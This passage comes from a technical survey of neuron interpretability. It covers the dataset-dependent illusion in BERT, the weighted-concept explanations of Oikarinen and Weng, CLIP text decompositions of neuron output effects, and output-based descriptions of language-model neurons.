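Accuracy above 50% does not in itself show that a neuron has learned anything. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that judges how similar two pictures look. The model's scores for individual neurons correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its neurons depended heavily on colour. Similarly, the generic descriptions that La Rosa and colleagues obtained from untrained networks consisted largely of colours. A description such as "black or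 blue or grey" may therefore be accurate without reflecting anything the network learned.

### When the peak depends on the dataset

A neuron's peak activation on one dataset may be well below its peak on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much this can affect an interpretation in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, its last layer produces a list of 768 numbers that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each position in the list as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

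On the Quora questions, the top examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia collections, they were sentences about events that began with a date. In the novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each set, viewed alone, would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

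Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT represents sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are often close together and resemble each other for reasons unrelated to that direction. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at its edge differ from those at another's. The annotators contributed too, because some reported patterns much more readily than others.

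When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten strongest activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one dataset were weaker than all ten from the other. A researcher who used only the dataset with the weaker activations would describe part of the neuron's lower range and mistake it for the peak.

Descriptions based on the whole activation range still depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each dataset into fifths by activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs changed steadily in the same direction in all four datasets. That is still far more than expected by chance, so some neurons do have a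 stable relation to certain words, but most relations found in one dataset did not hold in all the others. A weighted sum of concepts could likewise fail to hold in other datasets, even if it fits every activation in its probing dataset.

BERT may be an unusually difficult case. Each of its 768 numbers is a running total of contributions from many earlier units, and BERT does not set negative values to zero at this point, whereas a typical layer of ResNet-50 does. Training is therefore less likely to align single features with single positions.

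One partial remedy is to draw examples from a more varied dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word, using the Pile, a large collection of smaller text datasets. Each set of top examples came from at least two of these datasets, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose, because the top examples might then all come from the same source.

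## Fitting a weighted sum of concepts to a neuron

To find a weighted sum that fits a neuron's whole activation range, Oikarinen and Weng first build a table of which concepts appear in which pictures. They then use regression to shortlist concepts that help predict the neuron's activations. Finally, they add concepts from the shortlist one at a time until the prediction stops improving.

### The concept matrix

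The table, or concept matrix, has a row for every concept and a column for every picture in the probing dataset. Each entry is the probability that the concept is present in the picture. Oikarinen and Weng tested two ways of filling in the matrix.

One way to fill in the table is to use the labels that come with the dataset. The researchers supplemented ImageNet's classes with broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. A picture labeled "Siberian husky" therefore also counts as showing a dog and a mammal. Every entry is 0 or 1, and anyone can check it. But each picture has only one class, so any snow around the husky doesn't appear in the table. Some of the category names are also obscure, such as "leporid", which covers rabbits.

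SigLIP, the image-and-text model introduced earlier, can estimate the entries instead. It converts the picture and the name of the concept into two lists of numbers, and multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the products gives a similarity score s. The matrix entry is

P = σ(a·s + a·b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 when s equals −b, and a controls how quickly the probability approaches 0 or 1 as s moves away from −b. For example, if a were 50 and b were −0.1, similarities of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14 would give probabilities of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88.

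Oikarinen and Weng chose the a and b that minimize the total error between the probabilities and ImageNet's labels. For each picture and each class or broader category, the error is −log P if the label applies and −log(1 − P) if it does not. Confident mistakes add the most to the total. If a concept is absent, a probability of 0.99 adds 4.6, whereas a probability of 0.6 adds 0.9.

The same two constants apply to every concept, including thousands of nouns for which ImageNet has no labels. The labels are also incomplete. If a picture labelled "tennis ball" also shows a dog, the fit treats the dog as absent, which probably makes the probabilities somewhat too low. The regression can correct a consistent error by giving a concept a larger weight, but it can't correct errors that vary from picture to picture.

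The sigmoid suits pictures that contain several concepts because it gives each concept its own probability. If the probabilities had to add up to one, as CLIP's do, adding "pet" to the vocabulary would lower the entry for "dog" on pictures of pet dogs. In a vocabulary of thousands of words, an entry could depend as much on how many near-synonyms the word had as on what the picture showed.

*Beyond Top Activations* gives some idea of how accurate SigLIP is. It paired each of 2,048 neurons with a concept and measured how often SigLIP scored a random picture with the concept higher than a random picture without it. SigLIP did so more than 99% of the time for 1,059 neurons, but less than 60% of the time for 217, when guessing would give 50%. Even 99% allows many errors if the concept is rare. Each ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation pictures, so at that level about 500 pictures from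 other classes would, on average, score higher than a picture from the right one.

The vocabulary for the SigLIP version combines the dataset's class names, the labels in Broden (the dataset built for Network Dissection) and a list of 6,800 English nouns. For ImageNet, this comes to 8,438 concepts. To exclude concepts that do not appear in the pictures, Oikarinen and Weng dropped any concept whose five highest probabilities averaged below 0.5.

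### The regression

Oikarinen and Weng randomly split the probing dataset into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, which for ImageNet is 35,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pictures. They fit the weights on the training pictures, use the validation pictures to decide how many concepts to include, and keep the test pictures for scoring the finished explanation.

The regression finds the weights w that minimize

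sum of (predicted activation − actual activation)² + λ × (0.99 × sum of |w| + 0.005 × sum of w²).

The method predicts the neuron's activation by multiplying each concept's weight by the probability that the concept is present, then adding the results. The squared error covers every training picture, not just those that activate the neuron most. Of the five methods that *Beyond Top Activations* compared using human raters, it was the only one optimized for the whole activation range.

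The toy neuron from earlier shows how the squared error determines the weights. Its activation is 5 on two pictures of snow, 2 on ten pictures of dogs and 0 on eight pictures of neither. Let s be the weight of snow, d the weight of dog and c a constant added to every prediction. Without the penalty, the error is smallest when its derivative with respect to each unknown is zero, which gives

2s + 2c = 10,

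10d + 10c = 20,

2s + 10d + 20c = 30.

Each equation sets the total predicted activation for a group of pictures equal to the actual total. The groups are the snow pictures, the dog pictures and the whole dataset. Subtracting the first two equations from the third leaves 8c = 0, so c = 0, s = 5 and d = 2. These are the weights used for this neuron earlier.

The regression fits the whole range of activations, but squaring gives large deviations extra influence. If it could use only one concept, snow would remove 60% of the squared deviation from the mean and dog only 11%, although dogs account for two-thirds of the neuron's total activation. A short explanation will therefore still tend to start with whatever concept causes the highest activations.

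The rest of the formula is a penalty on the weights, known as the elastic net. With 8,438 concepts, an ordinary regression would give nearly all of them some weight. The sum of |w| prevents this by setting most weights to exactly zero. It increases by the same amount for each additional unit of weight, however small the weight is, so a concept gets zero weight unless including it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The table shows the effect on the toy neuron, using only this part of the penalty and leaving the constant free.

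| Penalty strength λ | Weight of snow | Weight of dog | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 14 or more | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

As λ grows, both weights shrink, with dog's reaching zero first, and the constant rises towards the neuron's mean activation of 1.5. A penalty on the sum of w², by contrast, rarely removes a concept, because it adds very little for a weight near zero. It mainly spreads weight across concepts that tend to occur together.

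To solve the regression, Oikarinen and Weng used a program that Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) wrote to simplify the last layer of an image classifier, where the score for each class is a weighted sum of thousands of neurons. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* showed that, with an elastic net, 20 to 30 neurons per class were enough to classify ImageNet pictures nearly as well as with all of them.

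Wong and colleagues' results also show why it isn't enough to fit an ordinary regression and keep the largest weights. When they kept only the ten largest weights per class in the original last layer of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell from 74% to 58%. In a last layer fitted with the penalty, it fell only from 72% to 70%. Without a penalty, much of the prediction can depend on many small weights, so a list of the largest ones can be misleading.

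### Choosing a few concepts

Oikarinen and Weng found it difficult to get explanations as short as five concepts from the penalty alone, because the results became unstable. They therefore use the regression only to rank the concepts, and choose among them with a greedy search, which adds the best available concept at each step and never goes back. Each round works as follows:

1. Take the ten concepts with the highest regression weights, leaving out those already selected or discarded.
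2. For each candidate, fit a small regression to the selected concepts plus this one, without a penalty. Measure how well its predictions correlate with the real activations on the validation pictures.
3. Discard every candidate that raises the correlation by less than 0.02.
4. Add the candidate that raises it most.

The search ends when all ten candidates fail or when the explanation contains ten concepts. The final weights come from the regression without a penalty, so they don't have the shrinkage shown in the table above. For the toy neuron, snow alone gives a correlation of 0.78 and dog alone gives 0.33, so the search adds snow first. Adding dog then raises the correlation to 1.

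The required gain of 0.02 in correlation becomes harder to reach as the explanation improves. If the current correlation is R and a new concept is uncorrelated with those already selected, adding it raises the correlation to √(R² + r²), where r is the new concept's own correlation with the neuron. The first concept needs an r of only 0.02, but when R is 0.35, the next one needs an r of about 0.12.

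This rule favours common concepts. Suppose a concept is present in a fraction p of the pictures and raises the average activation by D standard deviations. Its correlation with the neuron is then D × √(p(1 − p)). To reach 0.12, an ImageNet class that covers one picture in a thousand would have to raise the activation by 3.8 standard deviations. A category such as "dog", which covers about an eighth of the pictures, would need to raise it by only 0.36. So the search may leave out a rare concept even if the neuron responds to it strongly. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict activations across the dataset, but the explanation does not list everything that excites the neuron.

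The search can also miss useful combinations. It permanently discards a concept after one failure, although the concept might have helped later alongside others, and it stops after ten failures in a round even if the eleventh candidate would have passed. It also ranks concepts by signed weight instead of absolute weight, which puts concepts with negative weights below all those with a weight of zero, so it will almost never try them.

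### The constant at the end

The explanations that Oikarinen and Weng print end with the constant term, although the equations in their paper contain only concepts and their weights. The table gives both versions of the explanation for three neurons in the last stage of ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng chose the second and third neurons at random.

| Neuron | Explanation from labels | Explanation from SigLIP |
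|---|---|---|
| A | 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47 | 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44 |
| B | 2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44 | 3.52 × cup + 3.20 × lemur + 2.89 × Newfoundland dog + 2.55 × spitz + 1.97 × angora + 1.32 × mammal + 0.41 |
| C | 2.26 × birdhouse + 0.90 × rodent + 1.17 × slot machine + 1.12 × wind instrument + 0.55 | 5.03 × ocarina + 2.77 × birdhouse + 2.28 × rodent + 1.98 × harmonica + 0.52 |

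The last number is almost certainly the regression's intercept, like c in the toy example. The formula that Wong and colleagues give for their solver includes an intercept, which the penalty does not affect. In the solver's documentation, *glm_saga*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry also specify that the solver fits a standard PyTorch linear layer, which has an intercept by default. The printed values fit this reading, since for each of the three neurons the concept weights differ a great deal between the two versions, but the constants differ by only 0.03.

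Omitting the constant from the equations does not affect the correlation score, since adding the same amount to every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged, but the constant does matter for interpreting the weights. If the vocabulary had no word for dogs, the best fit to the toy neuron would be 3.89 × snow + 1.11. The constant would be the average activation on all pictures without snow, including those of dogs, and the weight of snow would be the increase above that average. A concept's weight can therefore depend on which other concepts are missing from the vocabulary.

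For explanations based on labels, the weights are simple to interpret when the categories do not overlap. Neuron A's activation averages about 0.47 on training pictures that show neither crustaceans nor wind instruments, and about 2.92 (2.45 + 0.47) on crustaceans. When one category contains another, their weights add up. A lemur is also a mammal, so the explanation of neuron B predicts 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92 for a lemur and 0.80 for most other mammals. The weight of 2.12 is how much more the neuron responds to lemurs than to mammals in general.

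SigLIP versions often have larger weights. Oikarinen and Weng attribute this to differences between the two concept matrices. For example, if SigLIP gives a typical picture of a lemur a probability of 0.6 instead of 1, the regression needs a larger weight to predict the same activation. Weights from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. Even within one SigLIP explanation, a concept may have a larger weight only because SigLIP assigns it lower probabilities.

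### How much each choice matters

Oikarinen and Weng changed parts of the method one at a time and scored the resulting explanations of neurons in ResNet-50's last stage. The score is the average correlation between a neuron's real activations on the test pictures and the activations that a second, larger SigLIP model predicts from the explanation.

| Version of the method | Average correlation score |
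|---|---|
| Standard: 8,438 concepts, SigLIP, greedy search | 0.377 |
| Vocabulary of 20,000 common English words | 0.356 |
| Vocabulary of 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.338 |
| CLIP instead of SigLIP for the concept matrix | 0.324 |
| Five concepts with the highest weights, no greedy search | 0.377 |
| Four concepts with the highest weights, no greedy search | 0.355 |

The larger vocabulary did worse than the standard one. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the list of common words is noisier and lacks some of the precise class names that describe ImageNet pictures well. Using only the class names achieved 90% of the standard score. This test probably favours class names, because ResNet-50 learned to distinguish exactly these classes and every probing picture belongs to one of them. Descriptions of neurons in an earlier layer, or in a network trained on something else, might depend more on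 the rest of the vocabulary.

Replacing SigLIP with CLIP had the largest effect. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from CLIP's training and how much from CLIP being a weaker model overall. The scoring model may also have favoured SigLIP, since the two belong to the same family and probably share some mistakes.

More recent models may not improve the concept matrix much. *Beyond Top Activations* used SigLIP to choose which pictures to show human raters, then tried other models in its place. SigLIP 2, a larger and newer version, reduced the error in the resulting scores by about 2%, while CLIP increased it by about 5%. DINOv3, also recent, gave an error between those of CLIP and SigLIP. This is only indirect evidence, because choosing pictures for raters requires less accuracy than estimating every entry in the matrix.

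The greedy search made little difference. With SigLIP, it matched the score of the five highest-weighted concepts while using 4.68 concepts on average. With labels, it did worse, scoring 0.292 with an average of 4.37 concepts, compared with 0.296 for the four highest-weighted concepts and 0.314 for five. Oikarinen and Weng call the results mixed, but they still prefer the greedy search because it can give simple neurons shorter explanations than complicated ones. In both versions without the search, they refitted the weights after choosing the concepts, so the comparison tests only the choice of concepts.

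The method takes about 4 seconds per neuron on a single Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017, so all 2,048 last-stage neurons would take a little over two hours. Running SigLIP on the probing dataset takes another 30 minutes, but only needs to be done once, because the same concept matrix works for any neuron in any network as long as the pictures stay the same.

### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

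A regression can separate the effects of two concepts only if some pictures contain one without the other. Suppose the vocabulary for the toy neuron also includes "pet", and the ten dogs are the only pets. Then 2 × dog, 2 × pet, 1 × dog + 1 × pet, and 5 × dog − 3 × pet all make the same predictions (leaving out snow, which is unaffected). All four have zero squared error, so we can't use the error to choose between them.

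The penalty narrows the choice but doesn't settle what the neuron responds to. The sum of |w| is 2 for the first three explanations and 8 for the last, which rules it out. The sum of w² is 4 when all the weight is on one concept but 2 when the weight is split evenly, so this term favours splitting it. Wong and colleagues note that this term makes strongly correlated features enter the regression together. The greedy search then reverses the effect. Once it has selected "dog", adding "pet" doesn't improve the correlation, so it discards "pet". The final explanation is 2 × dog, which doesn't show that "pet" would have fitted just as well.

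Real concepts rarely coincide, but the few pictures on which they differ can strongly affect the weights. Suppose nine of ten dogs are pets, the tenth is a stray, and the neuron's activation on each pet dog is 2. If its activation on the stray is also 2, the fit is 2 × dog + 0 × pet. If it is 1, the fit is 1 × dog + 1 × pet, and if it is 3, the fit is 3 × dog − 1 × pet. The predicted activation for a pet dog is 2 in every case, but the picture of the stray determines how the regression divides it between the two concepts.

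If two concepts have a correlation of r, the variance of their estimated weights is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were unrelated. This factor is about 5 at r = 0.9 and about 50 at r = 0.99. Such overlaps are common in WordNet because its categories are nested, so every dog is also a mammal. The SigLIP vocabulary adds near-synonyms, such as "seafood" and "crustacean" in the explanation of neuron A. The sum of these two weights is likely to be more reliable than either weight alone. Refitting the explanation on random subsets of the pictures would show how much each weight varies, but the published explanations give single values without error margins.

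Large samples reduce this instability, but even a precisely estimated weight does not show that the concept causes the activation. As with neuron 136, a positive weight for dogs could come from the snow around them if the concept matrix records the snow badly or not at all. A direct test would be to edit out the dog, leave the snow, and see whether the activation changes.

The weights also don't reflect how often a concept occurs. In the toy neuron, dogs have the smaller weight but contribute more of the total activation. The regression doesn't use the network's output, so a concept with a large weight may have little effect on what the network does. Measuring that effect requires an intervention such as ablation.

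### The reverse of a linear probe

Linear probing, a common technique, also relates neurons to concepts through a weighted sum, but in the opposite direction. It uses the activations of many neurons to predict whether a concept is present, to find out whether and where the network represents that concept. Oikarinen and Weng describe their method as the inverse of linear probing, since it predicts the activation of one neuron from many concepts.

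A linear probe and a weighted-sum explanation can make the same neuron look very different. A linear probe for dogs that used only the toy neuron would give a score of 0.33 for an activation of 0, 0.56 for an activation of 2 and 0.89 for an activation of 5, so it would rate pictures of snow as more dog-like than pictures of dogs. Yet the explanation 5 × snow + 2 × dog predicts every activation exactly. A poor probe result means that the activation does not reliably indicate a dog, but dogs can still have a consistent effect on the activation.

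With more neurons, the probe could succeed. If a second neuron had an activation of 5 for snow and 0 for everything else, subtracting its activation from the first neuron's and dividing by 2 would identify the dogs perfectly. A probe may therefore find a concept in a layer even if no single neuron is a good detector for it. The probe is better for finding out whether a network has information about dogs, while a linear explanation is more useful for finding out why a particular neuron was active.

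Linear explanations also differ from LIME, a 2016 method that uses linear models to explain a network's decisions. LIME approximates the network's output near one input and expresses it in terms of parts of that input, such as regions of a photograph. Its weights apply only to that input. A linear explanation describes a neuron inside the network and uses one set of weights for the whole dataset.

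### Missing locations

The concept matrix records whether a concept is in a picture but not where. For a channel in a convolutional network, the regression likewise uses only the average of the channel's grid of values. In the last stage of ResNet-50, this averaging discards nothing that the network uses, because the network next averages each grid in the same way.

In earlier stages, the next layer processes small neighbourhoods of the grid, so it matters where the high values are. A channel that is strongly active in one corner can have the same average as one that is weakly active everywhere, even though they affect later layers differently. Averaging also hides responses confined to a few positions, especially on large grids. At ResNet-50's standard image size, a value of 5 at a single position raises the average by 0.10 in the last stage, where the grid has 49 positions, but by less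 than 0.002 in the first, where it has 3,136.

Concepts that describe whole pictures are also a poor match for early neurons, which respond to small patches. If a channel detects curved edges, its average activation over a picture depends on how many curves the picture contains. "Bicycle" may partly predict that average, because bicycles have round wheels, but it describes what tends to surround the curves rather than what activates the neuron.

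The correlation scores are lower in the earlier stages of ResNet-50.

| Stage | Explanations from labels | Explanations from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.101 | 0.231 |
| Second | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Third | 0.131 | 0.265 |
| Last | 0.292 | 0.377 |

Oikarinen and Weng attribute the drop partly to neurons whose functions are harder to describe and partly to the lack of location information. The vocabulary probably contributes too. From the last stage to the first, the score falls 66% with labels but only 39% with SigLIP. Both versions lack location information, but the SigLIP vocabulary includes Broden's words for colours, materials and textures, which suit early neurons better than the names of animals and objects.

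The regression would work just as well with a separate column for each position in each picture. Oikarinen and Weng suggest using Broden's pixel-by-pixel labels, or a segmentation model that can outline any named object. But the matrix would become very large. With 8,438 concepts and 50,000 pictures, it already has 422 million entries. A column for every position would increase that to about 21 billion for the last stage and 1.3 trillion for the first, although larger image regions or a sample of positions would require fewer.

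## Describing a neuron's effect on the output in weighted text

A linear explanation predicts how active a neuron will be, but not how that activation affects the network's output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls such explanations input-based. An output-based explanation approximates the function from the neuron's activation to the network's output, with the other neurons in the layer held fixed. The paper treats the two as equally important and suggests that an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly with a different description for each.

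Gandelsman and colleagues explained neurons in CLIP by their effect on the output, and these explanations are also weighted sums. CLIP places pictures and texts in the same space, so researchers can look for texts that lie in the direction a neuron moves the output.

### How a neuron reaches the output

This version of CLIP keeps a running total for each patch of a picture and another for an extra position, the class token. After the last layer, it computes its output from the class token's total alone.

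A neuron's direct effect is what the neuron itself adds to the class token's total. In earlier work, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt found that the direct effects of CLIP's neuron layers are nearly the same for every picture, so they reveal little about how CLIP distinguishes pictures. The direct effect also leaves out the neuron's activations on the patches, which can reach the class token only if an attention head in a later layer copies them there.

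Researchers can instead change the neuron's activation, let all the later layers respond and measure the change in the output. Gandelsman and colleagues call this the indirect effect. It includes every path from the neuron to the output, but it can hide the neuron's role because other neurons often carry the same concept and self-repair can mask the loss, as in the layer 9 test described earlier.

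Gandelsman and colleagues therefore used the second-order effect, which covers only the route through later attention heads. For a picture I, it is

φ(I) = sum over heads h and positions i of [pᵢ(I) × aₕᵢ(I)] × (P Vₕ w).

Here pᵢ(I) is the neuron's activation at position i, and aₕᵢ(I) is the share of its attention that head h gives to that position when it updates the class token. The list w is what the neuron adds to a running total per unit of activation. Vₕ is the matrix that head h applies to whatever it copies, and P is the matrix that converts the class token's final total into the output. The sum covers every head in every later layer. (The formula omits some steps that rescale the totals, which Gandelsman and colleagues included in their experiments.)

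Only the part in square brackets depends on the picture. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 3 on one patch and 0 everywhere else, and only two later heads attend to that patch, giving it 50% and 10% of their attention. The second-order effect is then 1.5 times the first head's fixed direction plus 0.3 times the second's.

### One direction per neuron

Since each head has its own direction, a neuron's effect could point different ways for different pictures. Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction per neuron was enough to preserve CLIP's accuracy. For each neuron, they took the pictures with the largest second-order effects and computed the first principal component, which is the single direction that captures the most variation. They then used the approximation

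φ(I) ≈ x(I) × r + b,

where r is that direction, x(I) is the size of the effect along it for this picture, and b is the neuron's average effect.

In layer 9, the first principal component explained 48.2% of the variance in second-order effects, but only 11.0% of the variance in indirect effects, probably because the later layers respond differently to different pictures. Although the component left more than half of the variance in second-order effects unexplained, using only this component for every neuron in a layer hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. The discarded parts may cancel across the thousands of neurons in the layer, or be too small to change which class scores highest. The result is therefore better evidence that one direction per neuron is enough for classification than that one direction describes any particular neuron well.

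*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) found that one direction per neuron is not enough in a version of CLIP that processes images with a convolutional network. Using one direction for each neuron in the last layer cut accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four raised it only to 70.0%. Accuracy returned to 70.7% when each neuron had a separate direction for each of the 48 attention heads that follow, which means describing 48 directions per neuron. The full recovery follows from the formula, because a neuron's contribution through a single head always lies along one fixed direction.

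### From a direction to a list of texts

Since r lies in the space that CLIP uses for texts, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it as

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ,

where each t is CLIP's list of numbers for one text and each γ is a weight, which may be negative. They chose the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm from 1993:

1. Find the text that best matches the unexplained part of r, whether positively or negatively.
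2. Add it to the sum and refit all the weights to bring the sum as close to r as possible.
3. Subtract the sum from r to get the new unexplained part, and repeat until there are m texts.

They tried three pools of texts: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, and about 28,000 short image descriptions. They got the descriptions by asking ChatGPT for general characteristics of pictures from each ImageNet class, without naming the class.

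Neuron 4 in layer 9 is a clear example. With the larger pool of words, its top four texts are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", all with positive weights. "Closings" probably reflects schools and roads closing in bad weather, and Advent falls in December, so the list seems to mix what snow looks like with words used in connection with it. With the image descriptions, the top four include falling snowflakes, a person in extreme weather and a holiday service, all with positive weights, and a bucket on a construction site, with a negative weight. Other neurons are harder to interpret, such as neuron 2002, whose top words are "genres" (negative), "governance", "gravel" and "conserve".

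A word can get a negative weight even when the neuron moves the output towards it. For example, in a made-up space with two dimensions, "snow" is (1, 0), "frost" is (0.8, 0.6) and the neuron's direction is (1, −0.5). Multiplying the neuron's direction by each word's direction item by item and adding the results gives a match of 1 with snow and 0.5 with frost, so the neuron moves the output towards both. The algorithm selects snow first, which leaves (0, −0.5) unexplained. It then adds frost with a negative weight to correct for the overlap between the two words, and the final sum is 1.67 × snow − 0.83 × frost.

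The overall sign can be arbitrary too, because a principal component fits equally well if it points the opposite way. This probably explains why neuron 974's two lists have opposite signs. "Runners" and "races" have positive weights in the list of words, but a photograph taken during a race has a negative weight in the list of descriptions. The signs for sea creatures are also reversed.

### How many texts a neuron needs

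To test the lists, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced r with its approximation for all the neurons in layer 9 and measured accuracy on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set. They tried 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 texts per neuron. Accuracy approached the original only with 128 texts. The image descriptions gave higher accuracy than single words in short lists, but the advantage disappeared in longer ones.

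A full description of the layer would contain about 393,000 entries, with 128 weighted texts for each of its 3,072 neurons, which is more than anyone is likely to read. The published examples show only the top four texts for each neuron, and these are less accurate than the full list. Some of the neurons' 50 strongest pictures also show concepts that are missing from the top four texts.

A good fit with 128 texts is also weaker evidence of meaning than it may seem, because some of the fit may come from using so many texts. This CLIP model's output has 512 numbers, so 512 sufficiently different texts could reproduce any direction exactly, whatever they were about. Decomposing random directions with the same pools would show how much of the fit comes from the number of texts.

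The test also uses the true value of x(I) for every picture. It therefore checks whether the texts capture the direction of the neuron's effect, but not whether a reader could use them to predict when the neuron has an effect.

### Comparison with fitting activations

| | Linear explanation | Text decomposition in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| What the sum approximates | The neuron's activation on each picture | The direction in which the neuron moves the output |
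| What it requires | A probing dataset and a concept matrix | About 5,000 pictures, access to the network's weights and a pool of texts |
| Suitable networks | Any network that accepts the pictures | Networks with a shared space for pictures and texts, in which contributions add up on the way to the output |
| Length per neuron | Usually 4 or 5 concepts | Up to 128 texts |

The text decomposition needs a model like CLIP, whereas Oikarinen and Weng applied linear explanations to five image classifiers of three types, none of which needed to process text. In the convolutional version, Bu and Gandelsman could apply the decomposition only to the last layer. In earlier layers, the network sets negative values to zero after each addition, so a neuron's contribution no longer reaches the output as a separate term.

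The two methods can disagree about the same neuron without either being wrong. The toy neuron from earlier has an activation of 5 for snow and 2 for dogs. If it has a single output direction, it moves the output in the same direction for both, but only 40% as far for a dog, assuming that the later heads give both pictures the same attention. Suppose that direction is 0.8 × snow + 0.3 × dog. For a picture of a dog, the neuron then moves the output more towards "snow" than towards "dog", and other neurons have to correct this. The direction might not include dogs at all, even though dogs reliably activate the neuron.

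In CLIP, neurons whose output directions are related to an object generally seem to be more active where the object appears. Gandelsman and colleagues selected the 200 neurons whose directions most strongly matched a class name, positively or negatively, and averaged their activations at each position in a picture. The resulting map correctly classified 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for their previous method, which used direct effects.

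### Output-based descriptions in language models

A language model's output is a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, so researchers can describe a neuron by the tokens it makes more or less likely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways of doing this with descriptions based on top-activating examples:

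- VocabProj multiplies the neuron's output weights by the matrix that the model uses to score tokens, and takes the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores. It captures only the direct effect, which is nearly constant in CLIP but often informative in language models.
- TokenChange sets the neuron to a high value while the model processes 32 random pieces of text, and takes the tokens whose scores change most. It includes every route to the output.

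In each case, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the evidence. The study covered 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and 9,600 directions from sparse autoencoders in three other models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to write a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the input-based test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. A meaningless description would pass about half the time. In the output-based test, they amplified the neuron while the model containing it wrote text, and did the same with two random neurons. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

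Descriptions from top-activating examples did better on the input-based test, and the two output-based methods did better on the output-based test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. But even the best descriptions of neurons and of directions in the same kind of layer passed the output-based test only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for directions in the model's running totals. The output-based methods also needed much less computation than collecting top-activating examples. For all the neuron-layer directions in the smallest Gemma-2 model, VocabProj needed about 140 times less and TokenChange about 390 times less.

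The two kinds of description can complement each other. One component was active on sentences about business competition and made words about war more likely. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions for 100 sparse autoencoder directions in Gemma-2:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
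|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output-based description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the full set may contain more disagreement.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) discusses a Llama neuron whose input-based description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Changing the neuron's strength could flip the model's top answer from the capital, such as Austin, to the state, such as Texas, in most of the examples. A reader with only the input-based description would know where the neuron is active but not that it helps the model name the capital.

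Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined how often the tokens that activate a sparse autoencoder direction in Gemma-2 match the tokens it promotes. For each direction, they listed the 20 tokens VocabProj ranks highest. The input score is the share of the direction's top-activating tokens on this list, and the output score measures how much amplifying the direction promotes the listed tokens. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, but few directions scored high on both. A direction in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but amplifying it moderately had no clear effect on the text. A direction in layer 22 had an input score of 0, but amplifying it made the model write about hair.

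A direction can have a clear input pattern and still get a low input score, because both scores use the same list. A direction that is active on one concept but promotes another, as in the "war" example, would have a low input score however consistent its input pattern was. The output score is still useful in practice. When Arad and colleagues discarded directions with low output scores, their success at steering the model towards a chosen concept improved two- to threefold.

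A neuron's output weights can also mix several concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights into components that each promote a small group of tokens. They then fed the weights back into the model and prompted it to describe them. Removing one component made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the description, while removing a different component made them 14% to 24% more frequent. This shows that the model can distinguish the concepts in the neuron's weights, but during normal use the neuron promotes all of them whenever it is active.

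## Logical formulas, lists of meanings and split neurons

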